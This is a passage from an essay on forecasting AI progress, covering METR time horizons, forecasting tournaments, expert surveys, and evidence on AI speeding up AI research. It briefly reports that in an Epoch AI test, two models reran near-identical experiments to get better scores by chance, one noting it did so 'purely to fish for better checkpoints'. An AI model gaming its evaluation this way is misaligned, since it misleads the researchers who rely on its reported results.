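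The claim that AI progress would stall was false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

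AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The Millennium problems are a short list of famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

The claim that scaling alone won't reach AGI is still open. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Marcus could fairly call this an addition to scaling, and the claim might still be true even if developers reached AGI with enough such additions. In *Two years later*, Marcus stood by the essay and wrote, "I would absolutely raise the same concerns."

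Even if the claim is true, probably no one knew it in 2022, because the weaknesses of one generation of models are poor grounds for a claim about all later ones. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Two years later, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

Marcus began the essay with a failed prediction in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". Six years later, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

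People say "completely obvious" about things they think they know. But Hinton argued that deep learning is well suited to reading scans, which doesn't show how soon hospitals could do without radiologists. Marcus's reply is also incomplete, because a program might read scans better than a radiologist without replacing one. His reply counts heavily against the advice to stop training radiologists, but less against the forecast about accuracy.

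### A forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" with proven records, to give numerical estimates of long-term risks to humanity and to answer shorter-term questions. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% probability of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, which it did.

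Giving AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold treats a win as very unlikely without claiming to know that it won't happen. Evidence twenty times more likely if AI was going to win than if it wasn't would still have raised that probability to about 32%. One surprise also doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times.

In a broader comparison, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that did occur, while the specialists had given 24.6%. Longterm Wiki takes this to suggest that superforecasters systematically underestimate AI progress.

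They may well do so, but these averages can't establish it, because they leave out the advances that didn't occur. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10% to each of 50 possible advances, and five of them occur. The forecaster was perfectly calibrated, yet the average for the advances that occurred is only 10%. Someone who gave all 50 a probability of 60% would score much better on this measure despite being a much worse forecaster.

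The Forecasting Research Institute also scored all 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on AI and other subjects. It reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall.

The groups disagreed far more about extinction. The median specialist put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Structured debate barely brought them closer. The near-term results don't yet show which group to trust, since the institute still lists the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy as an open question in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

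### "Unlikely" and "dead end"

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science reported the result in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

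The headline is stronger than the answers, because calling something a dead end rules out success, and most respondents said only that success was unlikely. A reader who remembered only the headline could end up treating failure as known.

The 76% is also a share of people, not a probability. Suppose everyone in that group gave scaling a 20% chance of reaching AGI, and everyone else gave it 60%. The average would be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 60%, or about 30%. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, where some of the most relevant evidence is private.

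Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem refutes the claim that current methods could never solve a great open problem. It is weaker evidence against the view that AI can't choose good problems. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

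### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Sceptics underestimated AI, but so would anyone who had extrapolated from its earlier progress. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR says its original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anyone who extended that trend from one hour in March 2025 would have expected about seven hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours METR reported. METR now finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

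Early in 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A month later a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But the figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, so the forecast looks better now than it did after one month, though the comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks.

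The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was also surprised. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, there was a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

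METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

One of their methods was to keep the old model and discard every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. This is conditionalization, and it works only because the model had given the surprising outcome a probability above 0. The method moved the median date to February 2027, but it treats the factor of 1.7 as known, although METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3. The group's simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and none of these dates has arrived yet.

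### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In October 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said AI development at the company was accelerating and its models had begun helping to build their successors (凤凰网, *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发*, 2026). Google's safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was more restrained. It described parts of the research cycle as being automated, with AI agents writing most of the production code, but a person still had to review code changes before they were submitted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

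These statements are consistent, but none includes a measured speed-up. AI could write most of the code without making research much faster if the work is limited by how quickly people can review it. An outsider with only these statements could hardly have known how much AI was speeding up Google's research.

METR had far better access at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasons for this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, as METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

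Under E=K, the staff and their readers have different evidence because the staff know the redacted facts, while readers know only that evaluators who saw those facts reached this conclusion. Even the staff don't claim to know the exact figure, since much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Epoch AI tested a narrower ability that resembles the one in Ines's test. It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It then compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying older techniques. The other, Fable 5, achieved no real improvement.

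Newer models that seemed to have memorized the human method still couldn't match it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This is good evidence that AI had not automated research by October 2026, but weak evidence that it won't do so soon. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

### Two reasons for discounting a result

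People committed to a claim often look for reasons to dismiss results that conflict with it, and some of those reasons are good. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to compare models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

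Prior exposure to test questions can make scores too high, and faulty tests can make them too low. Neither fault depends on whether AI is close to a limit, so discounting the scores for both is like Jack discounting *The Times* because it had printed its report before the match. But someone who mentions only the first is still choosing evidence to suit a conclusion.

The other way to discount a result is to reason, "AI can't do this, so the score must be wrong." This is the dogmatist's argument that Harman tried to answer, but here the person may never have known that AI can't do the task.

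This example uses invented numbers to show how the two approaches differ. Ravi gives C, the claim that current methods will stall, a probability of 0.9. A model then gets a high score. A model that hadn't seen the problems would have a 0.2 probability of scoring that high if C is true and 0.8 if C is false. There is a 0.5 chance that this model had seen them, whether or not C is true, and in that case a high score was certain.

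| How someone treats the high score | Probability of C afterwards |
|---|---|
| Assumes the model hadn't seen the problems | 0.69 |
| Allows a 0.5 chance that it had | 0.86 |
| Learns from the training data that it had | 0.9 |
| Dismisses the score because C is "known" | 1 |

Ravi's credence in C should be 0.86. If an audit of the training data shows that the model had seen the problems, he can go back to 0.9, because the score is then not evidence for or against C.

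The two reasons are easy to confuse. If C is true, a high score would be surprising unless the model had seen the problems, so someone who is certain of C should raise their probability that the model had seen them from 0.5 to 0.83. They may then think they have found a fault in the test independently of C, when most of their suspicion comes from C. They need other evidence for that suspicion, such as the training data.

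Owen and Bye had that kind of support when they rejected the models' reported improvements. The records showed that both models had rerun nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Independent critics have also questioned METR's time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own.

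A fair criticism of a claim may end up supporting it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data because the human completion times are uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. Counting people's failed attempts makes the horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so someone who rejects the 27-hour figure still has to explain the trend.

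### One revision and one dissent

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away.

The main reason was that AI had gone from making elementary errors in mathematics to solving a famous prize problem in about three years. Patel grants that AI is much better at settling well-defined questions than at finding new theories. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training work better, and an experiment can show that. Persistence and skill at combining known ideas might therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics.

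In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs, but has given up the view that AI research would have to wait for those abilities. This is a reasonable way to revise a forecast, though it relies on an analogy, and Epoch's more direct test gave a discouraging result. It also takes a long time to check whether a research direction was a good choice, which makes it harder to train a model to choose one.

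Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50%. Such an explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil doesn't dismiss the recent results, and disagrees mostly about whether AI could keep improving itself many times over without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is "not sufficient to give high credence to that". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that explosive progress would follow. Davidson explains that a doubling of speed refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would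 prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

Because Erdil gives a probability, we can work out what evidence would change it. Odds of 1 to 4 on an explosion become even after evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

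### The failures people remember

Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold are famous because they look so bad in hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how often enthusiasts or sceptics are wrong.

Suppose sceptics and enthusiasts each make 100 forecasts and each get 20 wrong. After a year of spectacular results in mathematics, people retell 15 of the sceptics' failures and 5 of the enthusiasts'. Anyone who judged by these stories would think the sceptics were wrong three times as often. After a disappointing year, the numbers might be reversed.

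Forecasters who make precise predictions are also at a disadvantage. Hinton said "within five years", so anyone could check his prediction in 2021. The claim that scaling won't reach AGI has no date, so its supporters can go on defending it for as long as AGI hasn't arrived. A list of failed predictions therefore includes too many from people who named a year.

The 2022 tournament avoids much of this problem because the institute fixed the questions beforehand and counted both accurate and inaccurate forecasts. But 38 questions over three years are a small sample, and most claims that matter for catastrophic risk have much later dates or no date.
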